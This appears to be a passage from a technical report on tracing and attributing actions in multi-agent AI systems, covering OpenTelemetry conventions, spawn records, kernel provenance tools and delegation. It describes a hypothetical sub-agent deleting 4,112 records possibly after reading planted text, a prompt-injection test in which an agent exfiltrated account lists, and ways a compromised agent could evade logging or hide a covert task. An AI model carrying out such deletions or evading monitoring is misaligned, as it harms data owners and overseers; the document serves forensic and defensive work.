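TinyFish dates `gen_ai.agent.version` to version 1.40. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a post from a company that sells an AI gateway, version 1.42.0 moved the definitions to a separate repository in June 2026 so that the group could revise them on its own schedule. The new repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026. Wang also lists a `plan` operation there, for the step in which an agent decides what to do. The old list of attributes, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, now marks each entry as moved. That list has no attribute for an agent instance, a run or a delegation (a grant of authority to an agent).

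OpenTelemetry's own page labels its whole document on the generative AI conventions "Development", along with every `gen_ai` attribute, including the model name and the token counts. The stable entries in its tables are general attributes that other conventions share, such as the server's address. Some websites nevertheless describe parts of the conventions as stable. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, labels the core chat attributes "Stable / Release Candidate". The maturity of the project as a whole may explain the confusion. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry graduated in May 2026 from the CNCF, the foundation that hosts it.

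The label matters on day 40 because the employer's agents and the tool company's server may have used different versions of the conventions on the same afternoon. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing tracing software to keep the older names by default and let users opt in to newer ones through a setting. An investigator who searches only for `gen_ai.provider.name` will miss spans that have `gen_ai.system` instead.

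### What the spans leave out by default

OpenTelemetry makes the most revealing attributes opt-in, including the system instructions, the model's input and output messages, and the arguments and results of tool calls. Tracing software should not capture the instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and may contain personal data.

With default settings, the span for B's call would contain the tool's name, the times and possibly the call identifier, but not the filter that selected the records or the tool's reply that it had deleted 4,112 of them. The spans also would not show whether B obeyed planted text or mistook old customers for duplicates. The conventions do recommend recording how many tokens, the small units of text that models process, go into each request. A sharp rise between two of B's `chat` spans would suggest that B had just read something long,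 but the spans would not show what.

Missing content can also prevent attribution. The orchestrator gave A, B and C different parts of the database, so an investigator could distinguish them by their instructions even if every identifier matched. If span `c47d…` were missing but the instructions had been recorded, the investigator could compare each sub-agent's instructions with the filter in the tool server's log and perhaps find the one whose part of the database it matched.

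OpenTelemetry offers two ways to keep the text. Software can write it directly onto the spans, which suits test systems, or put it in separate storage and leave a reference on the span. The project recommends separate storage for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. This lets a company give engineers access to the traces while restricting who reads the prompts. Tracing software should run the upload step even for traces that it doesn't otherwise keep, so the storage may hold the text of a request whose spans were not saved. The project has not yet defined a common format for the reference. The storage may also have its own deletion schedule, so a span could point to a transcript that has already been deleted.

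## Spawn records: which agent started which

A spawn record is a log entry, made when an agent instance starts, that names the new instance and the instance that started it. It can identify B as the sub-agent that operation `2e90…` started, which none of the standard span attributes does reliably. Joining these records gives the spawn tree, with the orchestrator at the top and A, B and C below it. Without them, Dana's request could look on day 40 like four unrelated conversations.

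### What the record needs

B's record might look like this.

| Field | B's value | Reason for including it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instance identifier | `inst-b` | Separates B from other copies of its definition |
| Parent instance identifier | `inst-orch` | Places B in the tree |
| Root request | `req-dana` | Finds all the work for Dana even if a record in between is missing |
| Definition and version | `record-cleaner`, version 12 | Shows B's instructions and tools after someone has edited the definition |
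| Model | The exact model version | A parent or a setting can override the definition's choice |
| Task text | "Merge duplicates, customers G to P" | Shows what the parent asked for |
| Credential issued | The service account key's identifier, never the key | Links B to logs that show only the account |
| Start time | 14:02:52.2 | Rules B out of anything earlier |
| End time and exit reason | 14:04:48.0, completed | Rules B out of anything later, unless it resumed |

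The end time and exit reason belong in a second entry with the same instance identifier, so that nobody has to edit the first one. If the second entry is missing, the instance crashed, was still running, or finished without anyone recording it.

The task text is worth storing. In Anthropic's toolkit, when a sub-agent starts with a fresh context, the only part of its parent's conversation it receives is the prompt in the call that started it. That prompt would show whether the orchestrator told B to delete duplicates or only to list them. If the prompt contains customer data, the employer can keep the text in restricted storage and put a reference in the record.

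A version number doesn't help with an inline definition, which nobody saves. The record then needs a copy of the instructions.

Spawn records don't show which agent instance made the deletion. To attribute it to B, B's instance identifier must also appear in the deletion's log entry or on a span that leads to it.

### Rebuilding the tree

A short program can rebuild the tree and show what an instance started and how it came to exist, the two things investigators ask about most.

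```python
def build(records):
    by_id, children = {}, {}
    for r in records:
        by_id[r["id"]] = r
        children.setdefault(r["parent"], []).append(r["id"])
    return by_id, children

def descendants(children, start):
    found, queue = [], [start]
    while queue:
        for child in children.get(queue.pop(0), []):
            if child != start and child not in found:
                found.append(child)
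                queue.append(child)
    return found

def path_to_root(by_id, start):
    path, current = [], start
    while current is not None and current not in path:
        path.append(current)
        if current not in by_id:
            return path + ["RECORD MISSING"]
        current = by_id[current]["parent"]
    return path
```

`build` reads each record once and lists the children of every parent. `descendants` starts from one instance and finds its descendants one generation at a time, while `path_to_root` follows the parent identifiers up to the root.

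Suppose B had also started a helper, D, to compare postal addresses.

| Instance | Parent | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestrator | none | 14:02:41.0 | 14:05:20.3 |
| A | Orchestrator | 14:02:52.1 | 14:04:31.6 |
| B | Orchestrator | 14:02:52.2 | 14:04:48.0 |
| C | Orchestrator | 14:02:52.4 | 14:04:12.9 |
| D | B | 14:03:31.0 | 14:04:02.5 |

The orchestrator's descendants are A, B, C and D, and B's only descendant is D. The path from D to the root is D, B, orchestrator, and comparing the task text at each step can help find where the idea of deleting anything first appeared. If B had read planted text, the investigator would need to check B's descendants, because B could have passed the text on in D's task. D started 24 seconds after the deletion, so D can't have made it unless the clocks were badly wrong. A, B and C were all running at 14:03:07, and the tree alone doesn't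 show which of them was responsible.

Developers already use such queries. HexDocs' *Codex.Subagents* documents functions that list a thread's children or return a child's parent, in a third-party kit for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. CleverThis' *feat(auto-agents): archive entire task-tool subagent tree before DELETE root* changes the code of a system built on the OpenCode agent so that it searches for descendants generation by generation and archives their sessions before deleting the root. The archiving step never raises an error, so an incomplete archive could be mistaken for a complete one.

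### Nested spans and explicit parent fields

Claude Code records parentage through the nesting of spans in Dana's trace and, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, through two fields on the spans. The `agent_id` field identifies the sub-agent, and `parent_agent_id` identifies the agent that started it.

Nesting needs no extra fields and identifies the exact call that started the sub-agent. But one lost span can break the chain, and a script that B runs can nest under B as an agent would. Explicit fields appear on every model request and tool call, so if the runtime lost `2e90…`, the `agent_id` on `c47d…` would still distinguish B from A and C.

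The explicit fields are incomplete for Claude Code's main session, which has no `agent_id`, and for the agents it starts directly, which have no `parent_agent_id`. If the orchestrator were the main session, A, B and C would have an `agent_id` but no `parent_agent_id`, while D would have both. An investigator has to read the missing `parent_agent_id` as meaning the main session, and use the session identifier to find out which session that was. A program that treated A, B and C as having no parent would split Dana's tree into three.

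Nested spans also may not show when a sub-agent finished. Claude Code now runs sub-agents in the background by default, and the call that starts one returns immediately with the status `async_launched`, so the call's duration does not measure how long the sub-agent worked.

### What current products record

| Product | What identifies one sub-agent | Where its parent appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
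| Claude Code | `agent_id` | `parent_agent_id` and nested spans |
| Codex | A thread identifier | `senderThreadId` on the call that started it |
| OpenAI's hosted agents | The identifier of its agent span | The parent span |
| OpenClaw, in one tracing format | `childSessionKey` | The parent's span, which contains that key |

Claude Code doesn't put all nine fields in one place, but an employer can assemble most of them with hooks, which run the employer's own code at set points. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* describes one that runs before each tool call. When an agent is about to start a sub-agent, this hook receives the task text, the call's identifier and, if the caller is itself a sub-agent, the caller's `agent_id`. Two more hooks, one run when a sub-agent starts and one when it stops, receive that sub-agent's `agent_id`. To match a sub-agent to the call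 that started it, an investigator needs a small file that Claude Code keeps beside the sub-agent's transcript. According to *Inside the subagent trace file*, it contains that call's identifier. Inference Research's *Claude Agent SDK Tracing and Evaluation in Production* (2026) warns that events from parallel sub-agents arrive interleaved, so only `agent_id` reliably separates them.

Codex comes closest to producing a spawn record in a single entry. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the entry for a call between agents can include the sender's thread, the new thread and the prompt. A standard listing of threads leaves out sub-agents, so an investigator must request the `subAgentThreadSpawn` kind to see them. Codex can give sub-agents nicknames such as "Atlas", but OpenAI's *Subagents* describes these as presentation only, so they can't replace thread identifiers. *Codex Source Dive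 (III)*, a reading of the program's source code, reports that Codex saves each parent-child link and uses the links to rebuild the tree after a restart. Users can archive or delete a whole tree with its root, so one deletion could remove the evidence for every sub-agent in it.

OpenAI's *Tracing* gives an example for its hosted agents in which a root agent starts two sub-agents. Both sub-agents and the two calls that started them appear directly under the root, so the nesting shows which agent started the sub-agents but not which call started which sub-agent. To find that out, an investigator would have to compare the contents of the calls. The service's `agent_id` identifies an agent definition, since a customer can use it to list many sessions of one agent, whereas the `agent_id` in Claude Code identifies an instance.

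*Span Schema*, which documents the OpenClaw tracing format, has each child inherit its parent's trace identifier. Frameworks that follow only the OpenTelemetry conventions show parentage only through the nesting of spans. Google's ADK, whose workflow agents produce `invoke_agent` spans, provides at least this nesting. Some agents provide less. AAIF, a foundation for open-source agent software, describes Hermes as "more transcript-first", with parent-child timing still a feature request.

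### Hard cases

A sub-agent can outlive its parent. According to Anthropic, a background sub-agent in Claude Code can also leave a shell command running after its own turn ends. The parent field should keep its original value because it describes a past event. This differs from an operating system, which would assign an orphaned process a new parent. An investigator who searched only between 14:02:41 and 14:05:20 would miss anything such a child did later, but a search for the root request would find it.

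Retrying a task with a new sub-agent adds a sibling to the tree, usually with the same task text, but the failed sub-agent may still have taken the action being traced. Codex has a batch mode that starts one worker for each row of a table and marks the row as an error if the worker exits without reporting a result. The exit reason describes only how the worker ended, so the worker could have deleted thousands of records before exiting.

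Forking copies a conversation's history into a new conversation, which can mislead an investigator. Codex gives the copy a new thread identifier, and Anthropic's toolkit lets the model start a sub-agent as a fork of the current conversation. If someone had forked B at 14:03:30, the copy's transcript would contain B's delete call, although the copy never made it. A text search on day 40 would find the same deletion in two transcripts, and an investigator could tell which instance was responsible only from the start times. The record therefore needs an extra field for the source of the history. The source is not always the parent. If Dana had forked B by hand, B would be the source, but no agent would have started the copy.

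A resumed instance, by contrast, keeps its identifier in both Codex and Claude Code. It needs a resumption entry with the time and settings, not a second spawn record. Codex allows a resumed instance to use a different model, so the model in the spawn record may be wrong for the later work. Claude Code numbers events by process, so later events in a resumed session can have lower numbers, and Anthropic recommends sorting by time instead. A Claude Code hook can also postpone a tool call until someone resumes the session. Claude Code then records the call in the original trace, so an action from Thursday could appear in Monday's trace.

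Some agents take work from several others. In Codex, an agent can send a follow-up task to an existing sub-agent and wake it if it is idle. Suppose A had started a checking agent, E, and B later sent E some work too. E would still have one parent, because it started only once, but it would have acted for both A and B. Recording this requires an entry for each message, with its sender, receiver, time and text. Counting these messages as links turns the tree into a graph. `descendants` still works because it skips instances that it has already found, but `path_to_root` would have to return several paths. An investigator can rule out any message that arrived after the deletion. If both tasks arrived before it, the investigator can't tell from the links which one led E to delete the records, since E had both in its context.

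Finally, the parent can crash before the child's record is saved. Claude Code exports spans every five seconds by default, and Anthropic warns that killing the process loses whatever it hasn't sent. OpenAI builds its traces only after a turn ends. If spawn records were exported the same way, a crash could leave B deleting data under an instance identifier that appears in no spawn record. The program above marks such a gap instead of treating B as a root. If B's own entries include the root request, they can still be traced to Dana.

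### Who should write the record

Three parties could write it: the parent, the child, or the platform, meaning the runtime or hosting service that starts the instances.

| Writer | What it can omit | What it can get wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | A child that it started just before crashing, or the end of a child that outlives it | The child's settings, if the runtime overrides them |
| Child | Its own start, if it fails early, or its end, if someone kills it | Its parent, if it received an old or copied value |
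| Platform | Agents that start elsewhere, such as from a script that calls a model directly | The same field in every record, if its software has a fault |

Codex applies the parent's current permission settings to a new sub-agent even when the sub-agent's definition sets different ones, so a parent that copied the definition into the spawn record would record the wrong permissions. The parent is an especially poor choice to write the record if its model has to call a logging tool, because planted text could instruct the model not to call it.

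The platform is the best main writer of spawn records, provided that it saves each record before the child receives its task. *Codex Source Dive (III)* describes this order in Codex, which creates the thread, saves the link to the parent and then sends the first message. A crash between the first two steps would leave a thread with no recorded parent, but that thread would normally have no task. An employer using Claude Code can get a similar guarantee from the hook that runs before a tool call. Claude Code waits for this hook by default, and the hook can block the call if it fails to save an entry. This protection doesn't apply if the employer sets the hook to run asynchronously. The hook may also miss sub-agents that a workflow script starts, although Claude Code labels their spans with the script's run identifier.

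The platform could also issue each instance its own credential when it saves that instance's spawn record, so that an instance without a record couldn't reach the database. Dana's employer gave A, B and C the same service account, so the credential field can't distinguish them. A credential may also carry the authority of someone other than whoever started the instance.

A central writer can still fail for everyone at once, as happened during OpenAI's three months of missing audit events. Each child should therefore also write a first entry with its instance identifier and its parent's. If the platform recorded three starts for Dana's request but four sub-agents wrote first entries, the investigator would know that one start record was missing and which instance to look for.

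## Process trees and provenance graphs in operating systems

Operating systems had to distinguish short-lived, nested actors long before AI agents existed. One command on a server can start dozens of programs that finish within milliseconds, any of which may have changed a file. The records investigators use to tell those programs apart are well suited to the spawn tree of A, B and C. They are less useful for explaining why B would delete anything, and they can miss a sub-agent that never ran as its own program.

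### Processes and their parents

A process is a running program with its own memory. On Linux, one process creates another by calling `fork`, which copies the caller. The copy usually then calls `execve` to load a different program in its place. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process a number (PID) and stores its parent's number (PPID).

Linux has an audit facility that writes both numbers into its log. Red Hat's *Auditing the system* includes an entry for a failed attempt to read a protected file, which in shortened form looks like this:

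`success=no ppid=2686 pid=3538 auid=1000 uid=1000 ses=1 comm="cat" exe="/bin/cat"`

Process 2686 started process 3538, which was running `cat`. Given a log entry for every process start, the short program that rebuilt the spawn tree could rebuild this tree too, except that the process numbers are less reliable than they look.

The kernel reuses process numbers. After 40 days, a busy server's log may contain several processes numbered 3538, and an investigator who joins entries on the number alone could blame the wrong one. Adding the start time usually fixes this, since a machine rarely starts two processes with the same number at the same moment. Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that logs activity on Windows, gives each process an identifier called the ProcessGuid. According to Russinovich and Garnier (2024), in *Sysmon v15.15*, it is unique across a domain (a group of centrally managed machines).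 McCormack (2021), in *Structure of process GUIDs used in Sysmon ETW events*, worked out from samples that it contains part of the machine's own identifier, the start time in seconds and apparently a counter, but not the process number. He couldn't explain the last part and asked Microsoft to publish the format. Elastic's log storage and search software has a field for such identifiers and leaves their construction to whoever supplies the data. An agent platform that numbers its sub-agents 1, 2 and 3 in every session has the same problem and can fix it the same way.

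The other problem is that a process's parent can change. When a parent exits before its child, Linux assigns the orphan to the nearest living ancestor registered as a "subreaper", according to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)*, and the orphan's parent ID becomes the subreaper's. Many Linux systems use systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, as a subreaper. A program can therefore hide its origin by starting a helper that starts the real worker and exits at once. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way for a compromised agent to cut the link between its own records and a covert task. The defence, which also applies to spawn records, is to log the parent when the process starts, as Sysmon does, and never to rely on a later listing.

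### The login identifier

A Linux process runs under a user account, its `uid`, which determines what it may do. Users often switch accounts, for instance by using `sudo` to run a command as an administrator, so the audit facility also keeps a login identifier, the `auid`. Login programs, such as the remote login service, set it once, and every process started in that login inherits it. Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid(8)* warns against setting it in `sudo`, which would defeat its purpose. If Dana logs in and switches to an administrator's account, the `uid` changes but the `auid` still identifies Dana. The `ses` field likewise identifies the login session.

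This arrangement fails for services, and agents often run as services. In *auid of a script started by a daemon process* (Grubb, 2017), a mailing-list exchange, a user had logged in, switched accounts and started an application by hand. The log then attributed to that user everything other people did through the application. Grubb, who works on the audit system at Red Hat, advised letting systemd start the application, in which case the `auid` is −1, meaning that no login is behind it. If an engineer had started the agent platform by hand on Monday, the log would attribute Dana's agents' work to the engineer. If systemd had started it, the log would avoid this false attribution by naming nobody.

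If Dana had instead run the orchestrator from a terminal, the `auid` would correctly identify Dana for anything A, B or C did on that machine, but it wouldn't show which of the three acted. The closest equivalent in a spawn record is the root request, provided the platform sets it once, copies it to every descendant and never lets a sub-agent overwrite it.

### Searching backwards through a provenance graph

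Processes also influence each other through files, which a process tree does not show. In 2003 Samuel King and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan built BackTracker, which records both kinds of influence in a graph, now usually called a provenance graph. Its nodes are processes, files and file names. Each edge shows that one node could have affected another during a particular time interval. Creating a process adds an edge from parent to child, writing a file adds one from the process to the file, and reading a file adds one from the file to the process.

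Suppose A, B and C also ran shell commands in their shared sandbox, and the employer kept the sandbox's files and kernel log. On day 40 somebody finds a suspicious file, `delete_list.csv`, which lists the numbers of the 4,112 deleted records. BackTracker's search would start from this file and read the log from the latest event to the earliest. It keeps a time limit for each node, because anything that happened to a node after it passed on its influence can't have affected the file.

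| Time | Event | What the search does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:03:04 | Process 640 reads `prices.csv` | Skips it, since 640 is not yet in the graph |
| 14:03:02 | Process 640 writes `delete_list.csv` | Adds 640, with the limit 14:03:02 |
| 14:02:59 | Process 655 writes `notes.txt` | Skips it, since `notes.txt` is not yet in the graph |
| 14:02:57 | Process 640 reads `notes.txt` | Adds `notes.txt`, with the limit 14:02:57 |
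| 14:02:54 | Process 611 writes `notes.txt` | Adds 611 |

The result is a chain from process 611 to `notes.txt`, to process 640, to the list. Process 655 isn't in the chain because it wrote to the notes after 640 had read them. If A ran 611 and B ran 640, something A saved may have led to B's list. The trace of Dana's request wouldn't show that connection, because A and B never called each other.

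King and Chen tested the tool on honeypots, machines left exposed so that attackers would break in. It found the entry point in three real attacks and in a more elaborate one they carried out themselves. The log for a day with two intermingled attacks contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Searching backward from one altered program left 5,281 objects, and filtering reduced these to 24. During their own attack, they kept the machine busy serving web pages and compiling software, and the tool still reduced about 2.2 million objects to 56.

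The filters dropped minor helper processes, files that nobody had written during the period, and a few files, such as the shell's command history, that connect almost every login to every other. King and Chen accepted that ignoring such a file could remove a vital link. They also noted that, even without filtering, the chain breaks when an intruder steals a password and logs in with it later, because the connection runs through the intruder's memory. An agent that saves notes to an outside memory service and reads them in a later session can create a similar gap.

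### Capturing the whole system

Later tools widened what the graph covers. SPADE collects provenance from several machines, and a search for a file's ancestors or descendants continues from one machine to the next (Gehani and Tariq, 2012). Dana's case would need this because the deletion involved the employer's machine, the tool server and the database. However, both companies would have to run the software and answer each other's queries.

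CamFlow records provenance inside the Linux kernel, at the points where the kernel already performs its security checks. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017) describes its performance overhead as low. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) extended CamFlow to track individual threads, which are strands of execution that share a process's memory, and to build the graph directly in the kernel, which makes events easier to order. If a harness ran each sub-agent in its own thread, thread-level records could separate A, B and C where process-level records would merge them, though their shared memory would still connect them.

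Researchers are still working on the backward search. *Minos* (2026) uses four cooperating AI agents to run the search and judge which events matter, and reports more accurate and more compact results than earlier methods on 14 attack scenarios from public data sets.

### Dependency explosion

A backward search works well when processes are short-lived. A long-running process takes in many inputs and produces many outputs, and the log doesn't show which input led to which output. The graph therefore has to connect each output to everything the process read before it, a problem researchers call dependency explosion.

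*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a staged attack. A user kept a browser and an email program open for 29 minutes, visited 11 websites, read 14 emails and clicked a malicious link in one of them, which installed a hidden program. Searching back from that program led to the browser, which had 225 connections in the graph, any of which could have supplied the file. Timing didn't identify the source, because the browser writes files in a separate thread. The connection closest in time to the write was to Google, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the write.

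BEEP, a tool by Lee and colleagues, divides a process into units. Most long-running programs wait for requests in a loop and handle one on each pass, and all 94 programs that Lee and colleagues examined had such a loop. BEEP finds the loops through trial runs, without the source code, and modifies the program to log the start of each pass. It also logs the places where one unit leaves work in memory for another. An output then depends only on the inputs of its own unit and of the units that left work for it.

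Lee and colleagues picked 100 files at random from one person's day of computer use and found dependency explosion in 74 of them. BEEP reduced the graph in the browser case from 354 edges to 23. Across three staged attacks, its graphs were on average 40.93 times smaller than those from the ordinary audit log. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and enlarged the log by 12.28% on average, although Firefox's log grew by 37%.

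One case in the BEEP paper resembles an agent's work. An employee opened three secret files in a text editor and copied part of one into a web page on the company's server. The ordinary log showed only that any of the three secrets might have left through any of 38 connections. BEEP narrowed this to one secret and one connection. A later method, *MPI*, divides programs by the high-level tasks marked in their code, which avoids trial runs and gives cleaner graphs with less overhead.

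### What carries over to agents

Spawning carries over almost term for term.

| Operating system | Agents |
| --- | --- |
| Process number plus start time | Instance identifier |
| Parent's number, logged at creation | Parent field in the spawn record |
| `fork`, which copies the parent's memory | A fork of a conversation, which copies its history |
| `execve` with arguments | A sub-agent that starts with only a task text |
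| Login identifier | Root request |

Dependency explosion is worse for agents than for processes, because a process usually does what its program's code specifies, whereas an agent's next action can depend on any text in its context. Suppose an agent runs its loop 40 times, each time reading one item and then taking one action. If the passes were independent, there would be 40 links between readings and actions. But the harness sends the accumulated context to the model each time, so the first action could depend on one item, the second on two and the fortieth on forty, which makes 820 possible links.

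BEEP would divide the agent's run at each pass through its loop, which is easy to find, but this would remove the links that matter. If B read a planted note at 14:02:58 and called the delete tool at 14:03:06, the two events probably belong to different passes, and a graph split by pass would not link the deletion to the note.

The agent instance is a better unit. B started with a fresh context, so what A and C had read could reach it only through its task text or a shared file. If A, B and C had each read 30 customer records before 14:03:07, identifying B would reduce the candidate records from 90 to 30. Identifying the orchestrator would not narrow the records in the same way, because every sub-agent's report ends up in its context.

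Choosing among those 30 requires evidence about the model's decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends graphs whose nodes include instructions, retrieved text, tool calls and claims, because a plain log gives only their order. Such a graph still shows only possible influences. A method called AttriGuard replays an agent's decisions under changed conditions to infer whether a tool call came from the user's request or from untrusted text. An investigator would need to compare many replays, since models vary from run to run. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent runtime whose records link each model call to the resulting tool calls and their effects, and flag missing evidence. The paper doesn't present those links as proof of what caused an action.

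How much the kernel can contribute depends on where the sub-agents ran.

| How A, B and C ran | What the kernel log on the employer's machine shows |
| --- | --- |
| Each as its own process | Three processes with separate children |
| As tasks inside one harness process | One process, with everyone's shell commands beneath it |
| On a vendor's service | At most a connection to the vendor |

In the second arrangement, a sub-agent may consist only of requests to the model provider's API, interleaved with those of its siblings. It has no process number and no start or exit event, so no process-level record can describe it. Even in the first arrangement, the deletion left the machine as an encrypted message to the tool server, and kernel records would show only which process had the connection. Sysmon doesn't log network connections by default.

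### Watching agents from the kernel

Newer tools try to link kernel events to the model's output. They use eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the Linux kernel and run them when chosen events occur. The kernel checks each program before loading it, for example to make sure it will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of probes. One attaches to the encryption library and copies the agent's messages to and from the model in readable form. The other records new processes, opened files and network connections, but only for the agent and its descendants. AgentSight then links each model reply to later events using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether a file name, address or command in the reply also appears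 in the event. A second model checks the combined record for signs of trouble.

In one test, a project's instructions sent a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model flagged an attack. In another test, AgentSight followed six Claude Code sub-agents working on one project, recorded 3,153 events and showed that some sub-agents were waiting for files that others had locked.

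Zheng and colleagues write that the three clues together "definitively establish causal relationships", which is too strong for parallel sub-agents. A, B and C started within 0.3 seconds of each other, so their replies and commands could easily fall into the same time window. If they ran inside one harness, their commands would also share an ancestor process. Only the content would then distinguish them, and it couldn't if two of them ran the same command. The paper doesn't measure how often the tool linked an event to the right sub-agent. Still, the readable model traffic could reveal a sub-agent without its own process, because each request contains that sub-agent's instructions, such as "customers G to P".

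Agent-Warden, the tool that Cui and colleagues built, leaves the model's text alone and follows files. It marks the agent's process and passes the mark on according to four rules:

1. A child process inherits its parent's mark.
2. A marked process marks any file it writes.
3. A marked file marks any process that reads it.
4. When a marked child exits, its parent becomes marked.

In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script on the same machine later read it. A conventional application trace from Langfuse covered only the agent's own program, while Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each version of the tool on each of two machines. In one run, it recorded a read that happened tens of seconds after the agent's main work had finished. Because the test followed a planned script, it shows that the rules work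 as designed, but not how well they work with an unpredictable agent.

The mark is either present or absent, so it shows only that a file is connected to the monitored agents. An investigator would need the exported edges to see whether A's, B's or C's process wrote it. The fourth rule deliberately adds links even when the parent never used the child's output. Cui and colleagues also found that when a process is adopted, the tool may mark the adopter, such as systemd, instead of the original parent. Under the first rule, anything systemd started afterwards would then inherit the mark. The tool doesn't yet follow network connections, pipes between programs or files mapped into memory, so it would miss a deletion made through a tool server.

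The slowdowns that the tools' developers measured are modest.

| Tool | Test | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BackTracker | A machine serving web pages and compiling software | 9% |
| BEEP | Nine common programs | Under 1.4% |
| AgentSight | Claude Code on three programming tasks | 0.4% to 4.9%, average 2.9% |
| Agent-Warden | 1,000 rounds of starting programs and handling files | 0.2% to 3.5% |

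The figures are not directly comparable, because the machines and workloads differ and BEEP's figure excludes the overhead of the audit log it relies on. AgentSight's figure comes from three runs of each task. Storage is manageable too: BackTracker's busiest log grew by 1.2 GB a day, so 40 days would take 48 GB. But like other local records, the log survives a wiped sandbox only if the employer has copied it elsewhere. Agent-Warden keeps its file marks in memory and loses them on a restart, and an attacker who controls the kernel can falsify records before they leave the machine.

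## Why a trace does not show whose authority an agent used

Traces, spawn trees and provenance graphs record causation, such as one call leading to another or one instance starting another. Delegation connects a grant of authority to the actions it permitted. If B deleted the 4,112 records, the trace leads from the deletion to B and then to Dana. It doesn't show whether Dana's permission covered deleting anything, or whether B was using Dana's permission at all.

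### One grant over many traces, and two grants in one trace

Suppose Dana had given the orchestrator a month's permission to merge duplicate customers, and a timer started the work every night. Each run would get a new trace identifier, so after 30 nights her permission would cover 30 separate traces, and a search for `7c1e…` would return only one of them. *Artificial Id* (2026), a paper on agents that run continuously, calls this arrangement "standing delegation". The user sets the limits and the agent chooses its own next task, so a trace may contain no request from the user.

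One trace can also contain actions taken under different people's authority. Suppose the employer's compliance team had separately authorised the orchestrator to delete customers who closed their accounts years ago. While handling Dana's request, the orchestrator finds some and tells B to delete them. Dana's grant then covers B's merges and the compliance team's covers its deletions, but all of these actions share a trace, a sub-agent and a service account. Kasselman (2026), in a draft on authorising agents, distinguishes authority that a user delegates from authority that an agent obtains for itself, and one trace could contain both.

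To prevent a repeat, the investigator needs to know which grant the agent used. If the deletion relied on the compliance team's grant, withdrawing Dana's would not prevent another. The service account doesn't show which grant was used because, as *Artificial Id* points out, holding a user's credential is not enough evidence that the user authorised an action.

### The argument that traces can't settle it

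Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that nobody can recover delegations from ordinary telemetry. Both work at Splunk, a log-analysis company that Cisco owns. They define a delegation as a lasting grant from a user or service to an agent, independent of any single trace. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An observer has a set of events, the causal links between them, and each event's own attributes, such as the actor, action, resource and time.
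2. None of this data encodes the delegation under which an event took place.
3. There are at least two events and two delegations, so there is more than one way to divide the events between the delegations.
4. Because of step 2, the observer's data would be the same whichever division was true.
5. The observer therefore can't work out the true division from the data.

The paper's example of this is an agent that holds two delegations, *d1* and *d2*, over the same period. The last column of the table is not from the paper.

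| Event | Trace | Split by trace | Split by tool | Another split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads a Drive file | A | *d1* | *d1* | *d1* |
| Reads Slack messages | B | *d2* | *d2* | *d1* |
| Reads another Drive file | A | *d1* | *d1* | *d2* |
| Reads a Confluence page | B | *d2* | *d2* | *d2* |
| Posts to Slack | B | *d2* | *d2* | *d1* |
| Writes a Drive file | A | *d1* | *d1* | *d2* |

Mishra and Sharad present the splits by trace and by tool as rival answers that fit identical telemetry. In the printed example, the two splits are the same because trace A contains all the Drive events and nothing else. The last column fixes this by making *d1* a request to post a summary to Slack and *d2* a request to write a report in Drive, which is just as plausible. Six events can be divided between two delegations in 62 ways if each gets at least one. The general proof still holds because it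 works with any two different divisions.

### Is this true by definition?

The argument nearly assumes its conclusion, because step 2 assumes that the telemetry omits a fact and the conclusion is that nobody can read that fact from the telemetry. Its practical importance depends on whether step 2 describes real systems. Step 2 applies to Dana's case because A, B and C shared a service account and the OpenTelemetry conventions have no attribute for a delegation. Step 2 would not apply if the employer had issued a separate credential for each grant and the tool server had logged which one B used.

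The proof also treats every division as possible, whereas an investigator who has the text of the grants can exclude some. If Dana's grant covered only merging and the compliance team's covered only closed accounts, a backup showing which of the 4,112 customers had closed their accounts would help. This method works poorly when the grants overlap, and it assumes that something enforced their limits, since an agent can exceed its authority. Mishra and Sharad count an action under whichever delegation was active, even if planted text caused it, so an action recorded under Dana's delegation may not be one Dana allowed.

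### Why not just log a delegation identifier?

OpenTelemetry can already carry a delegation identifier as an attribute or in baggage. Mishra and Sharad reply that this only transports the value, and that an investigator also needs rules about what it means:

- **Who may issue it.** If agents can write any value they like, a compromised one can charge its actions to somebody else's grant. Mishra and Sharad would have a gateway, a component that sees every tool call routed through it, issue or check each identifier and tie it to an authenticated person or service.
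- **Lineage.** If B starts D with a narrower grant of its own, a search for Dana's identifier misses D's work unless a record links the two grants.
- **Absence.** An empty field could mean that nobody delegated the action or that the software failed to record the delegation. The gateway writes an explicit "unbound" value when it finds no delegation.

They add that tools must also describe actions in the same terms, or a shared identifier won't make their logs comparable. These are good reasons to specify the identifier carefully, but an employer could adopt the same rules with any log format. The underlying idea isn't new either. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, W3C's older provenance vocabulary, PROV, has a relation called `actedOnBehalfOf` that corresponds exactly to the delegation chain. Mishra and Sharad accept that their model could be a specialised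 version of PROV, and say their contribution is the rules for lineage, missing data and issuing identifiers.

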